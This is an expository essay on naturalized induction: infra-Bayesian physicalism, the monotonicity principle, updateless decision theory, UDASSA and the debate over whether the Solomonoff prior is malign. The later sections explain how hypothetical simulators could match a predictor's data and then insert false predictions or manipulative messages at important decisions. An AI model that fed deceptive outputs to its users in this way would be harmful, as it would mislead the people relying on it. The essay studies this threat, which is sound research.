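The agent can use quining to include its own code in the list of programs. This code takes a history of actions and observations and outputs an action. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the state of the physical world depends on what the code does after it sees a red room. Then the universe is running the code with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. Bensinger wanted a separate bridge hypothesis to link physics to observations, whereas Kosoy and Appel derive the link from the joint belief about programs and physics. When choosing an action, the agent can more or less ignore hypotheses under which its code never runs.

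To evaluate a policy, the agent restricts its beliefs to the cases where its code follows that policy, and takes the worst expected loss:

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \max_{\theta \,\in\, \mathrm{Br} \,\cap\, \top_{C_\pi}} \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[L(y, \alpha)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Br}$ is the average of the transformed hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and $\top_{C_\pi}$ contains the distributions confined to cases that fit policy $\pi$. The loss $L$ depends on the outputs and on which programs are running. The agent chooses in advance the policy with the lowest value, as in updateless decision theory.

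In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis can leave the agent's output open and link each output to the bill the agent gets. Restricting the hypothesis to "the agent takes the ten" leaves a world in which the agent has ten dollars. The agent does not search for proofs, so it cannot find a spurious one.

The agent must not be certain of its own action, though. If its hypothesis fixes that it takes the five, restricting that hypothesis to the case where it takes the ten leaves no probability, so the expected loss is zero. If losses are never negative, zero is the lowest possible loss and the impossible action looks optimal, an effect Kosoy calls "Nirvana". This resembles the chicken rule, since the agent favors any action it is sure it won't take.

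A more serious gap, shared with Garrabrant's market, is that a hypothesis could link taking the ten to getting nothing, and an agent that always takes the five would never find out otherwise. The theory makes the counterfactual well defined, but whether it is sensible depends on the prior and on how the agent learns.

Kosoy and Appel also limit which copies of itself the agent makes choices for. If its policy applied to every possible input, it would be choosing for copies that someone had started with false memories, and it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Their definition therefore applies the policy only to histories that the universe has run step by step from the beginning, and in which the agent's computer has given correct answers. Sleep does not break a history, because the inputs continue from where they stopped. They call this definition tentative.

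### Goals about computations

A physicalist agent can care about things it never observes, because its loss depends on which programs are running anywhere in the universe. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own code with pleasant inputs. For Soares's diamond problem, the designer picks a theory of physics in which diamond has a definition. The agent then tries to make the universe run that theory's computations for histories that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel work out a similar scheme for an agent that wants gliders in the cellular automaton Conway's Game of Life. They leave open how to treat theories of physics that involve chance.

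This avoids having to find carbon atoms inside an arbitrary Turing machine, but it makes a simulated diamond as good as a real one. Kosoy accepts this and told Filan that a physicalist agent does not care what its computations are made of. A diamond maximizer would presumably fill data centres with simulated diamonds if that took fewer resources. Someone who wanted real diamonds might not find this much better than Soares's example of a camera with a photograph of a smiling face in front of it.

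The number of identical copies of a program also makes no difference. Kosoy asks whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors contains one copy of its program or two. The question does not need an answer in this theory, because it only matters whether the program is running.

### The monotonicity principle

In the example with two programs, the agent could be sure that A was running but not that B wasn't. In general, the agent can never be sure that a program isn't running, because the bridge transform always allows for the possibility that more programs are running. Kosoy and Appel justify this by pointing out that any description of the world may be coarse, and a closer look might reveal small-scale processes that run programs nobody had noticed. Kosoy's example is that something beneath the level of quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering people.

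Judging policies by the worst case limits what the agent can want. Suppose program B simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 10 if B runs and 0 if it does not. B might be running no matter what the agent does, so the worst case is always 10 and the agent has no reason to prevent it. Kosoy and Appel prove that every loss function gives the same results as one that never increases when more programs run. They therefore require this of all loss functions and call the requirement the monotonicity principle.

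Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. No outcome can be worse for it than having neither experience, or better than having both in different copies. So for a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. For an agent with wider concerns, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world can never be bad, whatever happens there.

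A commenter objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. Kosoy and Appel thought the most likely explanation was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that people should accept the principle. Another possibility was that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so an apparent preference for death might reflect a belief in some kind of afterlife.

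They argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that followed the principle would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but something must already have gone terribly wrong if those were the only options. One of their footnotes describes a less remote case, in which an AI looking for a compromise between several users might create a separate world for each, and Alice's world could contain atrocities against Bob.

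In a review a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". The objection seems decisive against the 2021 version as an account of how an agent should choose, because it rules out a goal as ordinary as preventing suffering.

### A version without monotonicity

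*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with the mathematics, replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" one. Roughly, the new transform keeps only the possibilities in which as few programs are running as the hypothesis permits, then adds whatever the swap test requires. In the two-program example, this leaves {00, 01} when the physical bit is 0 and {10, 11} when it is 1. In both cases A is running and B is not, so an agent can now prefer that B not run.

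The post proves that applying the new transform to its own output changes nothing. It also proves that the transform can produce any belief about running programs that meets two consistency conditions. The correct outputs must be among those that physics leaves open, and the agent cannot be confident of a program's output unless the program is running.

Under the new transform, unlike the old one, narrowing a hypothesis can add possibilities. Suppose the agent in the example learns that B outputs 0. Its hypothesis is now narrower, but the transform classifies B as running, which the broader hypothesis had excluded. One could defend this result by arguing that the agent is part of the physical world, so once it knows B's output, its memory contains a record of that output. Kosoy and Appel made a similar point in 2021 when they asked whether there is an objective fact about which programs are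 running. The new transform's treatment of complete ignorance is harder to defend. An agent that knows nothing about how a program relates to physics becomes confident that they are unconnected, as a footnote in the 2025 post explains.

Kosoy and Appel considered a repair of this kind in 2021 but expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the monotonicity problem as resolved and names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Until that theory exists, nobody can tell whether the 2021 concern was justified.

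### Quantum mechanics as a test

A theory of agents in the real world must also handle quantum physics, which does not describe the world as an ordinary probability distribution over states. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that she had sketched a solution but had not written out the full proof. In her hypothesis, every measurable quantity has a definite value. The probabilities for each quantity on its own follow the Born rule, the standard rule for predicting measurements, but the hypothesis places no constraints on the correlations between quantities.

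Under the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the one in which the fewest programs run. Kosoy believed this would recover the usual predictions of quantum mechanics, with a single world instead of many branches. The picture isn't local, but as far as she could tell, it is consistent with special relativity.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024) develops the idea with examples and theorems, and calls the underlying framework "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy's 2022 explanation relied on monotonicity, so it does not automatically carry over to the version without monotonicity.

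### What is proved and what is missing

The 2021 theorems are mostly about the bridge transform. It exists for every hypothesis, and discarding $\alpha$ recovers the original hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel also show that, for a selfish agent, a Cartesian world can be translated into physicalist terms without changing the loss of any policy, provided the agent does not simulate itself on its computer. An agent that does so counts the simulated experiences as its own.

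No one has yet proved that a physicalist agent learns. Such a result is usually a regret bound, which limits how much worse the agent does than one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. Kosoy told Filan that simple bounds looked provable. For example, if an experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in with almost no loss, the agent's total loss should be about as low as if it had always known, though some experiments cause larger losses.

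Infra-Bayesian physicalism also lacks practical algorithms. Two one-bit programs have 4 combinations of outputs and 16 possible sets $\alpha$. Ten such programs have 1,024 combinations and $2^{1024}$ sets, so listing them all is infeasible. Kosoy told Filan that simple priors might allow efficient algorithms, whereas a Solomonoff-like prior would be uncomputable.

Soares asked for a set of worlds, a way of scoring an agent inside them, and weights for the worlds. The joint beliefs about programs and physics answer his first request. For scoring, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 does, the agent scores 10 bits. They did not define a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, though Kosoy told Filan that one could adapt Solomonoff's construction by using machines with an oracle as the source of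 Knightian uncertainty.

With a suitable prior, the theory would handle the anvil problem well. The agent's circuits would obey the same laws of physics as other machines. After seeing anvils wreck those machines, the agent would need a more complicated hypothesis to believe that its own was an exception. Once its machine was wrecked, the physical world would stop depending on the agent's code, so the code would no longer be running there. In the Heating Up game, the agent could account for the heat from calculations it orders its computer to do, because giving the order is an action. But its own search for the best policy, which may be a far larger calculation, still has no side effects in the theory.

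Kosoy and Appel's claim that bridge rules add no penalty to their hypotheses also depends on the missing prior. Each hypothesis still has to specify how physical states depend on the output of the agent's code, which for a robot made of atoms could take as many bits as a bridge rule. Kosoy thinks the prior should allow every possible link between programs and physics, and the agent should narrow them down with evidence. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the correct link has a short description.

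AIXI cannot discover physicalism as one of its hypotheses, because a physicalist hypothesis refers to the agent's source code and AIXI, being uncomputable, has no finite code. Kosoy and Appel argue that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent with a Solomonoff prior must have a long description, so it gives physicalism very little initial weight. A physicalist agent likewise gives Cartesian hypotheses very little weight, because translating a Cartesian world into physicalist terms also requires the source code. They suggest measuring program length relative to the agent's own code, so that neither view starts with a large advantage.

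## Whether a decision theory can replace bridge hypotheses and the prior

Infra-Bayesian physicalism derives the link between physics and perception from the agent's hypotheses about programs. Years earlier, Wei Dai, Vladimir Slepnev and Jim Babcock, all readers of Bensinger's posts, had suggested that an agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which picks a whole policy from its prior and never updates, might not need bridge hypotheses. Dai had also proposed that the prior might express what the agent cares about, in which case no fact would make one prior correct. If both suggestions worked, little of naturalized induction would remain as a separate problem.

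### One algorithm in two places

Slepnev explained the argument in the discussion of Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013). The agent has a prior over programs that might be the world. One of them might be a cellular automaton containing a computer that runs the agent. Nothing in that program marks where the agent ends and its environment begins, and the agent does not know what a transistor is. But it knows its own source code, and it tries to prove theorems of the form "if my code implements this mapping from inputs to outputs, the world program behaves like this". To prove one, it has to find the events in the world program that depend on its code, which may be voltages in transistors. The agent therefore proves how physics and perception are linked in each world, and needs no separate hypothesis about the link.

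Suppose a world program contains two rooms, each with a computer running the same algorithm S. Both computers receive the input "ready", and S must answer "left" or "right". Answering "left" produces 3 diamonds in room 1 and none in room 2. Answering "right" produces 1 diamond in room 1 and 4 in room 2. The agent wants as many diamonds as possible, wherever they are.

An agent that first asks which computer it is assigns some probability $p$ to being the one in room 1. If it treats the other computer's answer as fixed, it expects to add $3p$ diamonds by answering "left" and $p + 4(1-p)$ by answering "right", so it prefers "left" whenever $p$ is above 2/3. In that case both computers answer "left", for a total of 3 diamonds. A UDT agent instead calculates that the total is 3 diamonds if S answers "left" and 5 if S answers "right", so it answers "right" without using $p$.

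The method also works when the copies see different things. Suppose one room is red and the other blue, each computer has a camera, and the world produces 10 diamonds only if the two answers differ. The agent compares the four possible mappings from colours to answers and finds two that produce the diamonds. Both computers run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same mapping. Each then gives the answer that mapping assigns to the colour it sees.

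UDT also changes the choice between Cai's two hypotheses. Hypothesis B had simpler laws but needed an exception in the bridge, because a grey tile to the north looked cyan. In UDT, the world program would have to include whatever wiring makes Cai's code receive "cyan" from a grey tile, so the exception adds bits to the physical description. That leaves only one kind of complexity to penalize, which answers a worry Bensinger (2014) raised in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* about his own proposal, that designers might penalize complicated bridges too heavily or too lightly compared with complicated laws.

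### Bensinger's response

Bensinger agreed that bridge hypotheses were awkward, but he did not see how a reasoner could learn without them. A reasoner needs one part that takes in data and another that makes predictions. Without the second part, Cai would perceive colours but predict nothing, and without the first its beliefs would never change. If it had both parts but no bridge between them, it would collect data and never use them. Bensinger knew of only one candidate for avoiding this distinction, UDT, which does away with updatable hypotheses, but he said he did not understand it well enough to judge.

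His argument does not refute UDT, because a UDT agent uses its data to look up what its policy prescribes. However, the agent still has an input channel, and somebody has to specify what counts as an input.

Slepnev saw a bigger difficulty in specifying the agent's goals. They have to refer to the world program, but nobody knows what a paperclip is at the lowest level of physics. People only know how they perceive paperclips. Another commenter suggested giving the agent a module that recognizes paperclips, and a huge penalty for tampering with it. Slepnev replied that UDT would then need a mathematical model of how an agent gets its perceptions, even in strange cases such as a module that someone copies only if it wins a lottery. He also feared that the agent would hijack the module's inputs. He and another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, had tried and failed to define a UDT agent with goals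 about its own perceptions.

The two rooms show why this is hard. Suppose the agent wants diamonds only for itself. Its designer must then decide how much the diamonds in each room count. If those in room 1 have weight $q$ and those in room 2 have weight $1-q$, the agent answers "left" whenever $q$ is above 2/3, as before. UDT removes the question "which one am I?" from the agent's beliefs, but a selfish agent still needs the same number in its preferences.

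### Yudkowsky's list

In a 2014 reply to Dai, Yudkowsky granted that UDT plausibly answers one part of the bridging question. Suppose someone builds a copy of the agent with every voltage reversed, and reverses its code to match. Choosing a mapping for the original should logically fix what the reversed copy does, so the agent needs no extra belief about which voltage means 1. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but pointed out that this relies on UDT's "mathematical intuition" subroutine, which nobody knew how to build.

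This gap looks worse now than it did then. Slepnev's agent has to prove statements about what would follow from mappings its code does not implement, and some of these proofs may be spurious, as in the five-and-ten problem.

Dai argued that reducing one problem to another that has to be solved anyway counts as solving the first. Yudkowsky answered that Dai had at most replaced a small piece of a large problem with a question that UDT leaves open. Dai's standard is reasonable here, because any embedded agent needs an account of what its actions would lead to. But Yudkowsky also named four problems that this reduction does not address.

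UDT takes the prior over universes as given. Solomonoff's weights are the obvious choice, but the main argument for them, dominance, is about predicting a stream of data, whereas a UDT agent chooses a policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has since constructed priors over universes that contain the agent, but each of these universes is already divided into one agent's actions and percepts. Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses with no such division but did not define a simplicity prior over them, and how to do so is still an open problem.

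Yudkowsky also asked how an agent identifies the processes in a universe that are computationally equivalent to itself. Later work has made the most progress on this question with the bridge transform, but the transform is impractical to compute and requires the agent to know its exact source code. In the 2013 discussion, a commenter noted that people can recognize themselves from a rough and partly false self-image. Slepnev agreed that a theory of this kind of self-recognition would be useful and said nobody knew the mathematics.

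Another problem was how to reason with a map that is smaller than the territory, without simulating every atom. A person can plan a walk using a map on which they are just a dot. In Bensinger's nine-tile grid, Cai is likewise a single black tile. Nothing in the grid computes Cai's code, so a UDT agent would find no trace of itself in such a world and would conclude that its choices there made no difference. Dai thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might also produce reasoning at several levels of detail as a by-product. Yudkowsky compared this to expecting the development of probability theory to produce the one true prior. He predicted that a principled theory would require too much computation and would need further inventions on top of it. Logical induction, published two years later, fits his prediction well, since it is far too slow for practical use and does not specify which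 rough model an agent should use.

The last item was self-modification. Dai saw no difficulty in giving a UDT agent a fixed unit that turns sensory data into digital input. Yudkowsky asked what happens when the agent adds a sensor. An agent with a one-bit sensor and two possible actions has four policies to choose from. A second one-bit sensor raises the number of possible inputs to four and the number of policies to sixteen, but the original four policies take only the first bit as input. The agent could treat the upgrade as building a successor, but it would then need a way to trust the successor's reasoning, which was already an open problem. Yudkowsky found it more natural to give the agent bridge hypotheses and let it treat any event in its memory as an observation. Logical inductors come to trust their own later beliefs, but that result assumes their program never changes. No theory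 discussed so far shows how an agent should judge changes to its own hardware.

### An updateless measure of intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who then posted on LessWrong as Squark, tried to combine the two programmes. Her first attempt gave the agent an "innate model" of reality that already contained the bridging rules. It had a serious weakness: if the agent found even a small early violation of this model, it lost all grounds for trusting its own mind. In 2014 she proposed a second version, the updateless intelligence metric, which scores a piece of agent code $q$ by

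$$I_U(q) = \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[\,\mathbb{E}_L[\,U(Y(D)) \mid Q(X(T)) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\Big]$$

The formula involves two universes. $X$ is an ideal universe in which the agent's hardware always works as designed, and $N$ is the description of that hardware. $T$ is a random program that generates $X$, drawn with Solomonoff's weights restricted to programs that fit $N$. $Q$ extracts the code that the hardware starts with. $Y$ is the physical universe, generated by a second random program, $D$, which is drawn with Solomonoff's ordinary weights and no updating. The utility $U$ depends on $Y$. $\mathbb{E}_L$ is the expectation of a reasoner who is uncertain about mathematics.

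An anvil in $Y$ can smash the agent's computer, but nothing in $Y$ can affect $X$. The two universes are connected only by logic. If the process that writes the agent's code in $X$ resembles one in $Y$, then supposing that the first process writes $q$ gives us some information about what the second writes. Code gets a high score if its fragile copies in the physical universe tend to produce good results. Kosoy described the score as the value, by UDT's standards, of the decision to create the agent.

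This handles the anvil problem without a bridge hypothesis, and Kosoy said it gives input channels and other events in memory a similar status, which is part of what Yudkowsky wanted. But it needs a utility function that applies to every possible universe, so the problem of defining a paperclip returns. The term $\mathbb{E}_L$ is also a weak point. It finds each binary digit of the utility by comparing proofs of "if the code is $q$, this digit is 1" with proofs of "if the code is $q$, this digit is 0", giving shorter proofs more weight. When $T$ writes some other code, both statements are vacuously true, so the score depends on which has the shorter proofs. Researchers later found a counterexample to the idea that proof length separates good counterfactuals from spurious ones.

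### The prior as a measure of caring

All these proposals still need weights for possible worlds. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers what such weights could mean before an agent has observed anything. They might be beliefs about which world is real, or about which world the agent is in if all possible worlds are real. They might instead measure how real each world is. He objects that in each case the weights should represent total ignorance, but any particular choice contains information. Solomonoff's prior, for example, reveals which universal machine its author picked. Dai argues that the objection still holds if evolution built useful information into our genes, because evolution would then need its own prior.

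He leans towards a fourth reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much the agent cares about each world. This makes sense mathematically because an agent's choices depend only on probability multiplied by utility. Suppose an agent gives world A probability 0.8 and world B probability 0.2, and values a diamond in B four times as much as one in A. It will make the same trades as an agent that gives each world probability 0.5 and values all diamonds equally.

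On this reading, nobody has to justify their choice of universal machine, since preferences are allowed to be arbitrary. The choice of prior over universes, the first item on Yudkowsky's list, then has no correct answer. Dai acknowledges that this may just turn the choice into another hard problem about values, which might never be solved.

David Matolcsi takes a similar approach in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). He thinks someone who assigns a 50% probability to Bigfoot standing in the next room must be wrong in some important sense. Yet that hypothesis is short on some universal machine. The priors defined by different universal machines converge given unlimited evidence, but this doesn't help a person at the door, whose evidence is limited. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions, but otherwise prefers to compare what an action does across many worlds. For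 example, carrying an umbrella helps the versions of him in rainy worlds and inconveniences those in dry ones. This comparison still requires weights for the rainy and dry worlds, so the problem of choosing a prior remains as the problem of choosing those weights.

A commenter on Dai's post objected that if no fact determines which world is real, he might as well care only about worlds where everything goes his way. Dai replied that he doesn't do this because he cares about other worlds too, just as he doesn't change his utility function to make everything infinitely good. Dai asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were convinced that all possible worlds were real. If not, the commenter already cared more about simple worlds. This is a good answer to the objection that the view permits wishful thinking, at least for people whose preferences are already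 sensible.

The commenter's other objection was about learning. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger, and it had failed. He took this as evidence that he lives in a simple world and will continue to.

Dai's view can explain why an agent should act as if it learns. A policy's response to a history matters only in worlds where the agent's code receives that history, so the agent picks the response by comparing only those worlds, weighted by how much it cares about each. Unless copies or predictors link the worlds, this gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. After ten 1s, the agent bets on another 1 because it cares more about the worlds in which the 1s continue than about those in which they stop.

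But this does not explain why such bets have worked so well. For every world where the sun keeps rising, there is another with the same past where it stops tomorrow, and the agent has the same memories in both. If the weights describe nothing, past success cannot show that they were right. Solomonoff's error bound is also less reassuring on Dai's reading. The bound allows large errors only in worlds with long programs, which gives someone who thinks our world is probably simple a reason to expect few errors. For Dai, it means only that the forecaster doesn't care much about the worlds where it does badly.

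People who treat the prior as a belief can't prove that the world is simple either, but they can call a bad prior mistaken. A machine that cared mostly about Bigfoot worlds could fail constantly in ours and, by its own standards, have nothing to correct. To prevent this, its designers would have to give it weights close to their own, and Dai's proposal does not include a way to find those weights.

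The proposal is also hard to extend to mathematics. Another commenter on *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* noted that many things seem possible only because we are not logically omniscient. An agent that has not calculated some distant digit of π must give some weight to the digit being 7. If the digit is 3, there is no world in which it is 7, so the agent has no such world to care about. The weight looks like an ordinary belief, which a calculation can show to be wrong. Even an agent whose prior over worlds is purely a preference would therefore need a separate theory of logical uncertainty.

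## How a prior should locate the reasoner

Whether the weights on possible worlds are beliefs or preferences, they do not tell a reasoner what it will see next. A world contains a huge number of places where data could come from, so the reasoner needs weights for those too. As with Cai's laws and bridge, the usual approach is to charge for both by length:

$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the physics} + \text{bits for the location}$$

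The physics includes the laws and the starting conditions. The location includes where and when the data appear, and the bridge hypothesis.

Suppose two worlds fit everything a reasoner has seen through its camera. The bit counts here are invented:

| | Physics | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| World 2 | 240 | 90 | 330 |

World 1 has simpler laws, but it is vast and nearly uniform, so it takes a long description to single out one camera. In World 2 the camera is close to an obvious landmark, so a short description can locate it. If the prior counts only the physics, World 1 is about a trillion times more probable (2<sup>40</sup>). If it also counts the camera's location, World 2 is about a million times more probable (2<sup>20</sup>). Suppose a comet breaks up tonight in World 1 but not in World 2. A reasoner using the first prior is nearly certain that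 the comet will break up, while one using the second is nearly certain that it won't.

The weights of different locations in the same world also add up. If World 1 contained 2<sup>20</sup> copies of the camera with the same data, each taking 150 bits to locate, the two worlds would have equal weight. Anyone who can copy a reasoner can therefore change what the reasoner should expect.

### UDASSA

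Solomonoff's prior does this accounting implicitly, because a program that prints the data by simulating a world must also pick the data out of that world. Hal Finney and Wei Dai turned the same sum into a theory of what exists and what an observer should expect. In *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney describes it as the universal distribution plus the "absolute self-selection assumption". An observer-moment is a slice of someone's experience too short to contain any noticeable change. Its measure is the probability that a random program prints a description of it, and you should expect to be an observer-moment with high measure.

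Finney suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from two-part programs. One part creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other selects one of those observers. Both parts can be short compared with a program that spells out an observer's whole state of mind.

The theory gives sensible totals even in an infinite universe, where counting observers fails. But it has some odd consequences, such as giving more weight to the experiences of people near a conspicuous landmark, because those people are easier to point to. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), Matolcsi quotes a friend who thought that humanity had greatly benefited its souls by creating one such landmark, the hottest object in the known universe.

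Dai came to reject the theory. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), he imagines that a mad scientist has scanned you into a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly about a throw of a ten-sided die. If the die lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 extra copies of you. Across the ten equally likely results there are then 100 of you, 91 of them in the world where it landed on 0. Someone who counts observer-moments should therefore guess 0. But all the copies make the same guess, so guessing 0 would get the family support only one time in ten. The number of copies is irrelevant if what matters is the family.

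Dai also worried, in *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), that an AI built on this theory could never accept an uncomputable phenomenon, whatever evidence it saw. He still thought the theory was a useful stepping stone. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, he gave it up in favour of updateless decision theory.

### Reasoners who write the data

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior is "malign" because of the bits a program needs to locate the data it predicts within the world it simulates. Mark Xu set out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose we want to predict what a person will type. A program could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. The last may be the shortest, because the early universe is simpler to describe than a room, and the prior does not penalize long running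 times. But the program must still specify one keyboard, which takes many bits. A fourth kind of program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants deliberately reproduce the typing somewhere that takes few bits to specify.

The argument assumes that some very simple universes produce intelligent beings. Some of these beings must work out that their universe is simple and that whatever they write in easily described places therefore has noticeable weight in the Solomonoff priors that others use. They must also want influence elsewhere and be able to predict which data people will feed into such a prior before an important decision. They can then reproduce those data exactly, so that their output gains weight as the data come in, and give false predictions when the decision depends on them.

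Xu estimates the program's length using Conway's Game of Life, whose rules take about 6 bytes in the most favourable programming language he found. He allows 8 bytes for an 8-by-8 starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule such as "read this cell every so many steps". He rounds the total to 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, since nobody has found an 8-by-8 pattern that does this.

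Xu compares this with the megabyte or more of data that he thinks would precede an important decision. That comparison is misleading, because honest physics can also generate a megabyte of data from a short description. The relevant comparison is how many bits each hypothesis needs to locate our data. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 330 bits, as in World 2, and the simulators' universe takes Xu's 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The result then depends on how narrowly the simulators can select which streams of data to reproduce. If they reproduce 2<sup>60</sup> different streams, singling out ours takes about 60 more bits, and the simulators win by 142 bits. If they reproduce 2<sup>210</sup> streams, they lose by 8.

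The simulators can aim narrowly because of what Christiano and others call the anthropic update. They only care about data that someone feeds into a universal prior to make an important decision, and only if that prior uses a universal machine on which their own universe is simple. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring all the other cases saves 30 to 40 bits. An honest program that simulates physics and reads a camera does not save these bits. One could write a program that looks directly for "important predictions made with this prior", but it would have to define importance and describe the prior inside itself. Christiano expects this to take more bits than specifying a simple universe whose inhabitants work out both for themselves.

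### How well the argument survives

A program that outputs correct predictions and then a lie doesn't have to be longer than one that outputs only correct predictions. The lie would take extra code if the programmer had to write it in, but here it comes from the simulators' own plans.

Another reply is that beings inside a computation can learn their own physics but cannot see the computation's output, so they cannot tell which cell the program reads or whether it prints a given state as 0 or 1. Christiano answers that they can write to many likely places at once. If they guess wrong about a reading rule, the output under that rule is garbage, and the hypothesis that uses it quickly loses weight. They only need to satisfy a larger share of the possible reading rules than an ordinary camera does, and the camera's makers were not trying to satisfy any. The comparison seems right, though nobody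 has calculated either share.

In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects that the simulators live in a computable universe and the prior is uncomputable, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use an approximation, but a practical approximation would penalize slow programs, and a program that evolves a civilization which then simulates other universes is extremely slow. If the approximation runs the simulators' own universe, simulating it means simulating themselves, and a simulation of yourself always lags behind you. By the time they find the moment at which someone reads their output, that moment may be in their own past.

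A commenter replied that an expert on a panel of ten can guess what will impress a government without building a copy of the government. The example shows that influence does not require a full simulation. But the simulators have to match a long stream of data bit for bit before they gain any weight, and general knowledge of what governments like would not be enough for that. The objection makes the argument about the ideal prior weaker than its defenders suggest and leaves open whether that argument is relevant to any particular approximation.

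Simulators with different goals might also cancel out each other's influence. Xu doubts this, because a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilization interested in a given decision may outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equally weighted rivals could agree to each act with a 1% chance.

In a comment on Xu's post, John Wentworth raised a more basic difficulty, which is that Solomonoff's error bound applies in every computable world, so any program that makes false predictions must lose its influence given enough data. This is correct, but the bound can be large. Suppose the simulators' hypotheses together outweigh the honest one by 40 bits, and half of their weight goes to a lie at each important moment. Each lie that the data disprove reduces their lead by one bit, so the reasoner will give a falsehood about even odds on some 40 occasions before the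 honest hypothesis has equal weight. The simulators can also save their lies for decisions whose results nobody will check. Wentworth adds that the bound fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its forecasts, which is the normal situation for an embedded agent.

Cole Wyeth had long thought the argument failed, but partly changed his mind in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). He discusses a version by Dai in which the simulators' universe has the same laws as ours. An advanced civilization there builds a trillion physical replicas of our planet, with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. If each replica takes about as many bits to locate as the original, the replicas together outweigh it by about 40 bits. The civilization can also stop each replica after interfering and start again from an untouched one, so its advantage does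 not shrink as we see more days without interference.

Wyeth's original answer was that the simulators' hypothesis also has to specify which planet they copied. He now thinks much of this takes no extra bits, because the simulators only copy places where someone is making decisions. A reasoner using Solomonoff's prior does not start out expecting its data to come from such a place. The data could equally come from inside a star or a dust cloud, so it takes bits to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. Yet anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so it should not be surprised to find itself running on a machine. A hypothesis that avoids these bits therefore gains weight it does not deserve.

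Wyeth remains doubtful about the conclusion and guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce life fairly early and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care very much about other universes. A hypothesis that the simulators interfere must also specify when they do so. Few moments have short descriptions, so the fear of interference should eventually fade, though perhaps only after many years.

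### Naturalized inductors can be copied too

If the problem is that the predictor does not model itself as a physical object, naturalized induction should help. Jessica Taylor considers this in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, using an example in which people want to know what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They feed an inductor a string of sensor readings and use it to predict the next bits. Taylor suggests that a naturalized inductor might make the anthropic update itself, by taking into account that its data are the kind that someone feeds to an inductor. The simulators would then no longer gain an advantage from making that update.

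But aliens can build naturalized inductors too. If they guess the string of readings correctly, they can feed it to many inductors, followed by a manipulative message. Most of the inductors that have seen those readings will then see the message. An inductor on Earth that correctly regards itself as one of this group should predict the message, and its users will read it.

Finding a reason why simulated people aren't real does not help, because, as Taylor points out, aliens with galaxies to spare could use actual planets as "zoos", with nanobots to control what the person in the room writes. The inductor would then be making a correct inference about where most reasoners with its evidence are, and a better account of embedded reasoning would not change this.

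Taylor doubts that penalizing slow computation would work either. A hypothesis can use abstract reasoning about how common the zoos are instead of simulating them, and such reasoning can be short and fast. One commenter could not see how a reasoner would know what the aliens write without simulating them. That depends on how predictable the aliens' aims are, which nostalgebraist also identified as a gap.

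### Cheap bridge rules

Kosoy thinks the argument threatens any sufficiently powerful Cartesian agent that favours simple explanations, whether or not it uses Solomonoff's prior. In a review of Xu's post, she tells a story in which wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. The being understands the local physics perfectly and finds no hint of a simulation in it. But it also wants to explain why it is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid. A simulation would explain this neatly, because simulators would choose the point of view of whoever makes the important decision.

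For a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis that it is not in a simulation needs a long bridge rule, while the hypothesis that it is in one needs only a short one. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no separate bridge rules, so Kosoy argues that the simulation hypothesis loses its astronomical advantage. To regain it, the simulation hypothesis would have to explain something about the laws of physics that the other hypothesis cannot. For example, if simulators were known to prefer some value of the fine-structure constant, and our universe had that value, this would be real evidence of a simulation that the agent should take seriously.

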